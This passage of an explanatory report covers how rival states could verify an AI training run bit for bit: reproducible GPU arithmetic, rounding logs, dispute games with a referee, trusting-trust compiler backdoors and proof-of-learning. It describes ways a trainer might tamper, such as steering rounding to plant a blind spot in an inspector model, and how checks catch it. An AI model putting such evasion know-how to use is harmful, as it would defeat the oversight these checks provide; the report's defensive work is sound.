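*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how RepOps fixes the order of additions in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum of products. The entries do not depend on each other, so the GPU can compute thousands of them at once in any order. Within each entry, it adds the products one by one, from first to last.

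This is slower because the GPU can no longer split a single sum among its threads. The slowdown is greatest for small matrices, which have too few entries to keep the chip busy. Multiplying matrices 256 numbers wide took roughly three times as long as usual. Large ones took about 35% longer on one GPU and 60 to 70% longer on another.

These figures understate the slowdown in a modern training run. Arun and colleagues compared 32-bit calculations with other 32-bit calculations, but developers usually train in smaller formats on circuits built for them. Open-1B's run was five to seven times slower than well-tuned 16-bit training.

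It would have been slower still without 8-bit integers, which Donaghy and colleagues used for most of the multiplication. A sum of integers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so adding them in any order gives the same result.

Rhyner and colleagues note that Open-1B's developers say a replay works with any number of devices but report no replay on a different number than the original run used. Outsiders can test the claim with the published audit tool, and rivals should do so before they rely on the method.

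### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order. Both sides calculate in 64-bit precision and round the result of every layer to 32-bit. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the extra digits, which the rounding removes.

The trainer logs a rounding direction only when a value lies near the midpoint between two rounded values, and otherwise logs "ignore". Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999999 and the verifier's computes 2.5000001, the trainer gets 2 and the verifier would get 3, so the trainer logs "down" and the verifier rounds down to 2 as well. Copying the direction for every value would cause new errors. If the trainer has 2.9999999 and the verifier has 3.0000001, both normally round to 3, but a verifier following a logged "up" would round 3.0000001 to 4.

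With these corrections, the weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer could not know which values would need them and had to log an entry for every one. For a small language model, the log took about 20 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens. If the log grew in proportion to the number of tokens, training on 400 billion tokens would need about 15 petabytes, and a larger model would need more. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across several GPUs to future work. The method therefore suits short fine-tuning runs better than pre-training.

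The log also gives the trainer a way to influence the weights. A trainer who knows which GPU the verifier will use can find the borderline values and choose which way each is rounded. With 20 such values in each of 2,000 steps, the trainer has 40,000 binary choices. Srivastava and colleagues answer that every resulting model still comes from the agreed data and settings. They add that these models differ less from each other than models trained on the same data in a different order, so a client who would accept any order should accept these models too.

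That answer may satisfy an ordinary customer, but it does not satisfy rivals who have fixed the data order because they fear what a trainer could do with it. No one has shown that a trainer could use rounding choices to create a blind spot, but Srivastava and colleagues say the question needs more study. In their tests, rounding away five or six more binary digits removed the need for corrections. The parties could adopt this coarser rounding and allow no log, but a borderline case late in a long run might then cause a mismatch even if the trainer was honest.

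Arun and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nothing guarantees the differences stay within the extra digits. They also point out that the method always needs a more precise format than the one the parties want, so it loses much of the speed of low-precision training.

### Imitating the trainer's chip

A verifier could also reproduce the trainer's arithmetic exactly on other hardware, so the trainer would not have to change it. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices on its GPUs. NVIDIA does not fully document how Tensor Cores round, so the researchers fed them specially chosen numbers and worked out the rules from the results.

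In one test, researchers made a group of products cancel out and checked whether including the group changed the total. If it did not, the chip must add that group before anything else. They found that NVIDIA's Ampere generation adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the next eight. The later Hopper generation adds all sixteen products at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off the surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

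Badash and colleagues turned these rules into a program for ordinary CPUs. Its results matched the GPUs' on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The trainer can use the fastest available software without losing speed, but the verifier's calculations are far slower. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor, whereas a data-centre GPU needs less than a millisecond. That speed could be acceptable for checking a few disputed operations, but not for replaying whole training steps.

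Rules that match a GPU's results on random inputs may still be incomplete. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that an earlier description of one of the eleven NVIDIA GPUs it models gave wrong results for certain combinations of numbers. In Hawkeye, Badash and colleagues introduce the problem with a short sum that gives 0.0020 on an Ampere GPU and 0 on another GPU. The rules they later recovered for Ampere apparently give 0 for that sum too, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

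Badash and colleagues' program also covers only matrix multiplication. They have not yet built it into a complete model, and operations such as attention, which relates tokens to one another, will need further work.

### Making the sums exact

Rhyner and colleagues extend the advantage of integers to MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Each block of 32 numbers shares one scale, which is a power of two. Relative to that scale, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Counted in halves, these are whole numbers no larger than 12, so a product of two is at most 144. The GPU adds the products with 24 binary digits, enough for whole numbers up to about 16.8 million. If all the blocks had the same scale, it could add more than 116,000 of the largest products without rounding.

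In practice the scales vary, so CertiSum checks whether each sum is certain to fit in 24 binary digits. It adds up the absolute values of the numbers in one row and multiplies the total by the largest absolute value in the other. If the result is below 2^24, no partial sum can overflow, and the GPU's answer is exact whatever the order of the additions. If this check fails, CertiSum tries tighter ones, and if those fail too, it recomputes the sum with more digits. On web text, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of the results.

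With CertiSum, the AMD and NVIDIA runs that had previously diverged stayed identical for all 200 steps, with matching losses, final weights and optimizer states. In a second test on AMD chips, Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps, and the results still matched bit for bit.

This is the strongest published result covering two competing chip makers, though 200 steps on at most four GPUs is far from a full training run. The result also applies only to 4-bit training. Rhyner and colleagues expect the approach to work for similar formats, though wider ones would need more frequent recomputation.

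| Method | Hardware tested | Largest test | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, Arun and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 4.7 times |
| Fixed order, Donaghy and colleagues | 48 NVIDIA GPUs | Full pre-training, 1.6 billion parameters | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| Rounding log, Srivastava and colleagues | Three NVIDIA GPU types | Fine-tuning, 117 million parameters | Trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times, verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times |
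| Imitation, Badash and colleagues | Three NVIDIA generations, copied on a CPU | Single matrix multiplications | No change for the trainer, very slow for the verifier |
| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 200 steps, 8 billion parameters | 1.1 to 1.8 times |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because each team chose a different baseline. Exact sums appear to add little overhead relative to ordinary 4-bit training, for example, while Open-1B's figure compares 8-bit training with 16-bit training.

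### Sampled answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rounding can change the training data as well as the weights. The model learns from answers it generates, and a difference in the last bit can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks, and therefore the answer it learns from.

The software that generates answers makes this more likely. It processes prompts in batches and chooses its calculation method based on the batch size, so the same prompt can get a different answer on a busy machine than on an idle one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in which changes to the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of some answers by thousands of tokens.

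Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the weights with another, which creates a second problem. The update formula uses the probability that the model gave to each token. If the two programs calculate this probability differently, the training no longer follows the formula in the specification, even though it runs exactly the agreed code.

*Batch-invariant kernels* address both problems. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. *CoRun* (2026) calls it batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch and its position among them. Such kernels normally split a sum the same way for every batch size. CoRun instead fills each batch to a standard size, which makes faster kernels safe to use as long as only a request's position and neighbours change.

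The slowdown from batch invariance has shrunk quickly. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that results vary because of how the software switches between them. By fixing those choices, they kept the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

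The program that generates answers often splits the model across more GPUs than the program that updates it, so the two can calculate different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this with a tree of additions that stays the same for any number of GPUs. With it, both programs calculated identical probabilities.

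Developers have their own reasons to adopt these methods. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, a reinforcement learning run with standard software collapsed, while one with matching probabilities remained stable. DeepSeek says it uses batch-invariant, deterministic kernels throughout pre-training, post-training and everyday use, with minimal loss of speed. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that rivals would not be asking a trainer for anything unusual.

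When an inspector's answers are exactly repeatable, a verifier can regenerate a logged answer and demand an exact match, instead of only judging whether the model could have produced it. The specification should tie each random draw to the prompt's number and the token's position, so that the order in which prompts arrive does not matter. Batch invariance does not guarantee the same results on another maker's chips. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison, none of the systems that fix the order of computation for generating answers offers that guarantee.

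### When the hardware makes a mistake

An honest run can fail a bitwise check even if the software is perfect, because a hardware fault can change a result without triggering an error message. This is called *silent data corruption*. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, report that such faults can look like harmless rounding noise, but can also cause sudden jumps in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. In tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they repeated the latest training step whenever they detected a suspicious update, which limited the damage.

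Their detector looks for faults that could harm the model. A bitwise check has to catch the harmless ones too, since a single flipped bit alters every later hash. Larger runs will have more faults. At an assumed rate of one per million GPU-hours, a run on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days would have about 14.

Suppose a chip flips a bit at step 41,207. The verifier replays the run from the checkpoint at step 41,200, and its hashes match the trainer's through step 41,206. The trainer then repeats step 41,207 on another machine and gets the same hash as the verifier. Both now know that the original result was wrong, but they can't tell why, because the evidence would look the same if the trainer had secretly added an example to that batch.

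Whatever caused the mismatch, the safest rule is for the trainer to return to the last state on which both sides agree and continue from there. This removes any hidden change a dishonest trainer has made, though an honest trainer loses some computing time. Accepting the faulty weights, noting the incident and carrying on would save that time, but a trainer could then insert altered weights and blame a faulty chip.

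This rule is practical only if the verifier finds errors early. If it starts checking after the run has finished, a flipped bit near the beginning means repeating almost the whole run. The verifier should therefore replay steps during training. The trainer can reduce the risk by repeating some steps itself, preferably on a different machine, because a chip with a permanent defect may produce the same error twice.

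### What holds on rivals' own chips

Rivals may each want to use chips they make themselves. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit tool works on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs. Rhyner and colleagues add AMD GPUs for 4-bit training. None of these projects reports a test on Huawei's Ascend chips or Google's TPUs, and there appears to be no public evidence of bitwise-matching training on either.

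The closest work on TPUs is *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which compares AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, across TPUs, GPUs and CPUs. It covers running a finished model, not training one, and its title suggests that the results do not always agree.

A fixed order of addition might not be enough on a new chip. Arun and colleagues assume that all the hardware follows the same standard for rounding each operation. They started with 32-bit arithmetic because compliance with the standard is most widespread there. Rhyner and colleagues point out that chip makers round intermediate results differently in the smaller formats, so the same order can give different bits. Integer arithmetic is the more promising basis for a new type of chip because integer sums need no rounding. The remaining operations would still need matching code.

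A state without suitable GPUs could replay steps on its own x86 or ARM processors. This would be slow, but the verifier wouldn't have to rely on the trainer's chip supplier. This approach doesn't help if the trainer wants to run on Ascend, since somebody would first have to write and test reproducible operations for that chip.

RepOps is only partly open. Donaghy and colleagues published the training code and the audit tool but describe RepOps as proprietary. Arun and colleagues had earlier pointed to a public demonstration of the library on some Llama models. Outsiders can use a demonstration to compare results, but they still need the source code of the version that trains the inspector. Microsoft's RepDL is an open-source library that works on the same principle, though Rhyner and colleagues list it as evaluated only in 32-bit, with no reported speed measurement.

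The parties may not need to share a library. If the specification states the exact order of every addition and the rounding of every operation, each side can write its own library. The two libraries' results must then match bit for bit, so a change made by only one side would show up as a mismatch. Both sides would have to do more programming, but neither would need to trust code from the other or from a company.

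The parties should try this on the actual chips before signing. A trial run of a few hundred steps with a throwaway seed would show whether the hashes match, and hashing the output of each operation would show where they first differ. Ordinary training data rarely produce extreme values, so the trial should also include artificial inputs such as subnormals, near-ties in rounding and sums that almost cancel.

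## Each party trains its own copy, and how a mismatch is settled

Once training can be repeated bit for bit, the most direct check is to run it twice. State A and State B each carry out the whole joint specification on their own machines and compare the hashes of their final checkpoints. Neither has to inspect the other's cluster, logs or staff. The drawbacks are that training must be run in full a second time and that both states must hold all the data, so the method cannot be used when some of the data are secret.

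### What each side can conclude from equal hashes

If B followed the specification and its machines made no mistakes, B's file is correct. If A's hash matches B's, A has the same file, however A produced it. If the hashes differ, A's file is wrong. B can conclude this without judging A's honesty, and A can reason about B in the same way. Leaving aside flaws in equipment that both sides use, a false result can pass only if both cheat by agreeing in advance on the same false weights.

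Two rivals, A and B, have little reason to collude on a flawed inspector if only they will rely on it, but they may have a shared interest against others. If a third state also plans to rely on the inspector, A and B could train it to overlook something they both do. The third state should then train its own copy from the specification or pay someone it trusts to do so.

A party could also save money by skipping its run and repeating the other side's hash. If B does this, B has checked nothing, A has lost a check on its own hardware, and outsiders see two confirmations when only one party ran the training. The parties can prevent simple copying by exchanging commitments to their final hashes before revealing them, as they did with the seeds. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) adds a "proof of independent execution", in which each party mixes a private secret into the hashes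 of its intermediate states. A party that skipped its run could still produce these from the other side's checkpoints, though not from the other side's hashes alone, so both sides should keep their checkpoints to themselves until they have exchanged commitments.

### Why a mismatch calls for a referee

If the hashes differ and B was honest, B knows that A is wrong. But A will say the same about B, and outsiders who see only the two hashes can't tell which side is right. The two states still have to decide which file to install.

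*Refereed delegation* settles such disputes. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) for a customer with a weak computer who hires several cloud servers and wants the right answer even if only one is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a working prototype for ordinary Windows programs.

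If two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a step that both parties began in the same state and finished in different states. At least one party computed that step wrongly, and a referee can find out which by recomputing only that step.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, turned this into a "verification game" for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which can perform only very small computations itself. They devised the idea independently but credit Canetti and his co-authors with the earlier version. Srivastava and colleagues adapted the game to training neural networks, with an auditor who repeats the run and a judge who can do very little computing.

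### The search by halves

For a run of 100,000 steps, the procedure is as follows.

1. Each side hashes its state after every step. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its root. Each side sends its root to the referee, which commits it to all 100,000 hashes at once.
2. The two sides agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for their hash after step 50,000, along with the 17 or so other hashes that prove it belongs to the tree. If the two hashes are equal, the search continues in the second half of the run. If they differ, it continues in the first half.
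3. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until the sides agree on the state before a step and disagree on the state after it.
4. Both sides repeat that step and hash the result of every operation in it. The referee searches these hashes in the same way for an operation on which they differ.
5. The referee recomputes that operation.

The first search takes 17 rounds, because 2^17 is 131,072 and 2^16 is only 65,536. If the step contains 10,000 operations, the second search takes 14 rounds, since 2^14 is 16,384. After these 31 rounds, the referee needs to recompute only one operation out of a billion.

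Suppose A slipped an extra example into the batch at step 61,804. The first search would then go like this:

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Equal | 50,000 |
| 2 | 75,000 | Different | 25,000 |
| 3 | 62,500 | Different | 12,500 |
| 4 | 56,250 | Equal | 6,250 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 61,803 | Equal | 2 |
| 17 | 61,804 | Different | 1 |

A could try to mislead the search by committing to false hashes for some of the steps. This would change which step the search ends on, but A would still lose. Throughout the search, the two sides agree on the start of the remaining stretch and disagree on its end. B's hashes are all genuine, so whichever step is left, A is claiming a wrong result from a correct starting state.

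Each side can store one checkpoint every 100 steps, as in the sample specification, instead of all 100,000. Ten rounds are then enough to find the 100-step stretch where the mismatch began. Both sides replay that stretch and need seven more rounds to find the exact step.

The sample specification also requires a hash of the full state at every step, so the referee can skip the first search and compare two lists of hashes, each about 3 megabytes. The search is useful when hashing every step would take too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple M3 processor. At that rate, 100,000 hashes would take 17 days on one such machine.

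### How Verde settles a dispute

Verde, the protocol that Arun and colleagues designed for machine learning, replaces the halving with larger batches of hashes. Each side saves, for example, 100 evenly spaced checkpoints during training and sends all their hashes to the referee. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and both sides re-run the stretch of training just before that checkpoint, saving 100 new checkpoints. In a run of 100,000 steps, this narrows the disagreement to 1,000 steps, then 10, then 1, so it takes three rounds instead of the 17 that halving needs. In general, with c hashes per round, a run of t steps takes about log t / log c rounds, as Teutsch and Reitwießner calculate for their own game.

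Saving more checkpoints takes more storage but reduces the computing time spent re-running training. With 100 checkpoints per round, each side re-runs about 1% of the training and needs a few terabytes to store the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. With 20 per round, each side needs only a few hundred gigabytes but re-runs over 5%.

In Verde's second phase, both sides list every operation in the disputed step, including those that compute the gradients and update the optimizer. Each entry records the operation, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from these entries, so a party can't commit to one account of the step in the first phase and give a different one in the second.

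The referee then looks at the first record that differs. What happens next depends on the type of difference:

- **The operation itself differs**, or its connections to other operations do. The referee looks up the correct version in the specification.
- **An input differs.** Each input comes from the training data, the previous checkpoint or an earlier operation, and both sides have already agreed on all of these. Only the honest side can prove that its input matches.
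- **The inputs match but an output differs.** The referee recomputes the operation.

Only the last of these requires much computation. If A added an example to a batch, the referee can settle the dispute by comparing the batch with the signed manifest.

Recomputing one operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the largest operations can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. An example in Teutsch and Reitwießner's paper shows how to narrow a dispute over a matrix multiplication even further. If the disputed entry is a sum of 4,096 products, B sends its running total after each product, and A has to name a total that doesn't follow from the one before. The referee then multiplies two numbers, adds the result to the previous total and rounds it as the specification requires, which a person could do on paper. This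 method depends on both sides adding in the same order, which RepOps ensures.

Arun and colleagues tested RepOps on three language models, and the slowdown varied with the model and the GPU. Training DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, took 3.6 to 4.1 times as long as with standard software. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.7 times as long on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 4.7 times as long on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.3 times as long.

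These figures measure the overhead of reproducible arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that two servers together would need less than ten times the computation of one ordinary run, whereas a cryptographic proof would need at least 10,000 times as much. They do not report how long a complete dispute takes, so the parties should rehearse one.

### Who can referee between states

In Teutsch and Reitwießner's game, the judges are the thousands of computers that maintain Ethereum, though any system that everyone trusts could replace them. Arun and colleagues also consider Ethereum but point out that its built-in machine has no native support for floating-point numbers. Two states would more likely choose a technical institute in a neutral country, an international agency, or a commission to which each appoints members. No such body exists for this purpose, but it would need only a handful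 of ordinary computers and no access to either side's data centre.

The two sides wouldn't need to trust the referee much, because both can check its work. The referee publishes the disputed operation, its inputs, the two claimed outputs and the verdict. A and B each recompute the operation on their own machines, and any other government can do the same. If the referee wrongly rules against B, B can show the error to anyone with a computer. To avoid arguments about the referee's equipment, each side could supply one machine and the referee a third from another manufacturer.

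The referee cannot force a state to accept the verdict. On a blockchain, the loser automatically forfeits a deposit, but here the consequences depend on the treaty and on how other states react. The procedure does give the honest side stronger evidence to show those states than its own word.

This kind of referee is possible only because the two runs should match exactly. The dispute game in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts small differences. The team measured how much the result of each operation normally varies between types of GPU, and a challenger can dispute a result that falls outside that range. The method slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.3%, and none of the team's attempts to get a manipulated result past the measured limits succeeded.

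For the final ruling, though, Yao and colleagues need a committee in which most members are honest. Rivals would find it hard to agree on one, since each would want to fill it with allies. The alternative to a committee is to compare the result with the largest rounding error theoretically possible, but that looser test let through up to 2.4% of the attacks on one model. Yao and colleagues also tested only finished models, and in training, small deviations that the rules allow might add up over 100,000 steps. Exact arithmetic is therefore worth the slowdown for an inspector.

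### Stalling and false disputes

A party that expects to lose could stop answering. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore set a time limit for each round, and whoever misses it loses. They also make a challenger who raises a false alarm pay for the resources it wasted. Srivastava and colleagues count a trainer's refusal to answer as a failed audit.

The deadlines have to leave time for replaying steps. If the original run took 60 days, re-running 1% of it on the same cluster takes about 14 hours, so one day per round is realistic. At that pace, the 31 rounds of the search by halves could last a month, while Verde's three rounds and one list of operations would take four days. Rivals should prefer Verde's version for this reason alone. A broken connection would be a weak excuse for missing a deadline, because an official can read out a 64-character hash over the telephone.

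Penalties work less well against a party that benefits from delay. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of someone who stands to lose 1,000 units of currency when a computation finishes. If the deposit is only 10 units, that person may submit a false result to delay the computation. A state hiding a breach could have the same motive, and it might accept losing a dispute to keep the inspector out for another month.

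The parties can compare hashes during the run, for instance every 100 steps, to limit what either gains by stalling. Once both have accepted a hash, neither may reopen the steps before it, so a dispute never covers more than the last 100 steps. The honest side can continue training during a dispute. The agreement should also require both sites to install the winner's file.

Teutsch and Reitwießner worried more about the opposite problem, that nobody would bother to check. Verifiers who almost never find an error soon stop looking, so their system deliberately requests a wrong result in about one of every thousand tasks and pays a large reward to whoever reports it. Rivals have a stronger motive to check, but their staff may still become careless after many matching hashes. An occasional planted error, known only to the referee and the side that submits it, would test whether the other side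 is still comparing hashes.

### Hardware faults in two runs

The honest side is guaranteed to win only if its machines work. If a faulty chip flips a bit in B's run, B loses the dispute just as a cheat would. At the assumed rate of about 14 silent faults per large run, two runs would have nearly 30. If the sides compared only their final hashes, they would almost certainly find a mismatch, and both files would probably be wrong.

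This is another reason to compare hashes during training. When two hashes differ, each side should first replay the disputed stretch on different machines. If a faulty chip caused the mismatch, the side that used it will see that its new result matches the other side's, and it can admit the mistake, return to the last agreed state and continue. A referee gets involved only if both sides stand by different results after the replay.

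A party that alters a step and blames a hardware fault gains nothing, because returning to the agreed state removes the change. The parties should still record each fault, so that a side can be asked to explain if its chips seem to fail mainly on batches about its own breaches.

### When both runs contain the same flaw

Equal hashes prove that both sides ran the same computation, but not that it was the one in the source code. A flaw hidden in a chip or closed-source library that both sides use would corrupt both runs in the same way. The hashes would still match, so neither side would call the referee, and a referee with the same equipment would get the same wrong result. Baker and colleagues mention that a state trying to defeat verification might use accomplices in the supply chain to plant hardware backdoors.

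Reading the source code carefully doesn't rule out such a flaw. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture on "trusting trust". A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a machine runs. It is also a program, usually compiled by an earlier version of itself. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden rules. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both rules to that version. Once the first such compiler has been built, the attacker can delete the rules from the source code, and every later version of the compiler will still contain them.

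Under the sample specification, both states build the training program with the same compiler and compare the results. The comparison exposes a side that changes its own build, but not Thompson's attack, since the compiler would put the same backdoor in both builds.

David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure called *diverse double-compiling* in 2005. It uses a second compiler (Y) whose origin is unrelated to that of the suspect compiler (X).

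1. Compile the source code of X with Y. The result, X1, will not be identical to the existing program file of X, because Y translates code in its own way. But it should behave exactly as the source code of X prescribes.
2. Compile the source code of X again, this time with X1. Call the result X2.
3. Let X compile its own source code, and compare the result with X2 bit by bit.

If X has no backdoor, X and X1 behave identically, so they must produce the same file from the same source code. If X contains Thompson's backdoor, the file it produces also contains the backdoor, but X2 does not. The test works only if compiling the same code always gives the same file. Y may have faults, as long as it doesn't contain a matching backdoor. Each rival can run the test separately, using a compiler it trusts.

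Diverse double-compiling needs the compiler's source code, so it does not help with closed libraries, firmware or the chips themselves. For these, the two training runs can be compared instead. If A trains on one maker's chips with its own library, and B trains on another maker's chips with a separately written library, a hidden flaw will go unnoticed only if it is present on both sides and changes exactly the same bits. The software entry in the specification would then have to list separate hashes for each state's software, and define the arithmetic precisely enough that both versions give the same result.

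No published project has completed a full training run this way. The closest anyone has come is the 200 matching steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips. If both states own NVIDIA clusters, a cheaper option is to train on those and replay a sample of the steps on other makers' processors, which the audit tool by Donaghy and colleagues already supports. A flaw that affects every step would show up at once, but one that affects a single step in a run of 100,000 has only a 1% chance of falling within a random sample of 1,000. The audit tool also uses RepOps on every type of processor, so an error in the parts that all versions of RepOps share would produce the same wrong result on every processor.

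## Proof-of-learning: logging one run and recomputing parts of it

Training the inspector twice takes twice as much compute. To use less, State A can train it alone and keep a detailed log, from which State B recomputes as much of the run as it can. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early form of this plan. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, recomputes the steps between them, and checks the hashes against a single root hash that covers the whole run.

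Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned the idea into a full protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Standard training software does not reproduce a run exactly, so they compare the weights themselves instead of hashes and accept small differences. They intended the protocol for ownership disputes and for companies that spread a training run over hired machines and want to check the results.

### What the trainer records

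Jia and colleagues write the record as (W, I, H, A):

- W holds the model's weights, saved every k steps. The number k is the *checkpoint interval*.
- I lists which training examples went into each batch.
- H holds a hash of the data in each batch.
- A holds the settings, such as the learning rate, the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function.

W takes up most of the space, and Adam's running averages roughly triple its size.

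The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This stops a thief from copying the record or claiming to have published it first. The hashes in H let the trainer keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, while preventing the trainer from inventing data afterwards to fit the weights.

Two rivals with a joint specification already hold I, H and A for pre-training, so the trainer supplies only W.

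### Replaying a stretch of training

The verifier loads a checkpoint W(t), runs the next k steps with the recorded batches and settings, and obtains its own weights W′(t+k). It accepts the stretch if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights. Suppose a model has only two weights. If the trainer recorded 0.500 and 0.200 and the verifier gets 0.503 and 0.196, the distance is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005.

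Each replay starts from the trainer's checkpoint, so rounding differences from earlier stretches do not carry over. The verifier can also replay stretches in any order, or several at once on separate machines.

The verifier also has to check where the run began. Otherwise a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, and claim to have started from a lucky set of random weights. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of weights in each layer with the one that the named random generator should produce. In their experiments, the test detected training in one image classifier after seven steps on average and in another after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing.

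For an inspector trained from scratch, the verifier doesn't need this test, because it can compute the starting weights from the joint seed.

If a run starts from an existing model, Jia and colleagues also require proofs for that model and every earlier model in the chain. Each extra proof is another chance for an honest trainer to fail. If an honest proof passes 98% of the time, all four proofs in a chain of four pass only 92% of the time. Post-training often has several stages, so an inspector's chain could easily be that long.

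### How far apart honest runs end up

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay, or the verifier will reject honest trainers. It also has to be well below the distance between two independently trained models, or a trainer could pass off an unrelated model. Jia and colleagues estimate this upper limit, the *reference distance*, by training the same architecture twice on the same dataset with different starting weights and a different batch order.

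They measured both limits on two image classifiers. ResNet-20 learned to sort the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into 10 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 did the same for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Each model went through its 50,000 training images 200 times. One such pass is an *epoch*, and with 390 steps per epoch, the whole run took 78,000 steps. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows, with the errors also expressed as a share of the reference distance:

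| Comparison | Share of reference distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a single step | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Replay of the whole run, deterministic operations | 0.569 | 41 |
| Replay of the whole run, ordinary operations | 0.955 | 68 |
| Two independently trained models | 1 | 71 |

When the verifier repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same batches, the resulting model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. No tolerance can separate honest from dishonest trainers at that distance. Deterministic operations reduced the reproduction error by less than half, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50, they did not reduce the reproduction error.

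The verifier therefore has to replay short stretches. When it replayed a single step, the replay error was a thousand times smaller than the reference distance, so a suitable tolerance was easy to find. Jia and colleagues found that saving one checkpoint per epoch, as developers commonly do, kept the error on CIFAR-10 below that of a full replay with deterministic operations. They concluded that a trainer doesn't need to save every step.

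The verifier should set k, because a longer interval needs a larger tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe an earlier attack that worked only because the attacker could choose k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, which let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. The attack failed when they reduced k to 10 and the tolerance to 0.01.

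### Storage and checking time for a small model

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so one checkpoint takes 1.08 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Over E epochs of S steps each, a trainer that saves a checkpoint every k steps stores E × S / k checkpoints. If the verifier replays Q stretches per epoch, it recomputes E × Q × k steps. The table shows the result for Q = 1, assuming the original training took ten hours.

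| Interval k | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 1.5 minutes |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 7,800 | 1 hour |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 10 hours |

Saving fewer checkpoints means each check takes more computation. With one checkpoint per epoch, the verifier has to replay at least a whole epoch per check, so checking one stretch in every epoch means repeating the entire run. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving the weights in 16-bit format, which they say adds very little error. Rivals who compare exact hashes could do this only if the training itself used that format.

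The verifier also sees more data than the number of replayed steps suggests. According to Jia and colleagues' formula, replaying 200 of the 78,000 steps would reveal about 40% of the training images, because every epoch goes through the whole dataset in a new order. The share would be much smaller for a language model trained on each document only once.

### Why the original scheme checks the largest updates

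In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and replays the Q largest moves in every epoch, rather than a random selection. Honest updates tend to be small, because a large one can overshoot the point where the error is lowest, while a forger who takes shortcuts usually has to make a large change to the weights somewhere.

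They tested this by joining the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another. The jump at the join was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any genuine update, so replaying the largest update in each epoch was enough to catch it. Replaying the same number of randomly chosen steps would have caught the jump only once in 390 attempts.

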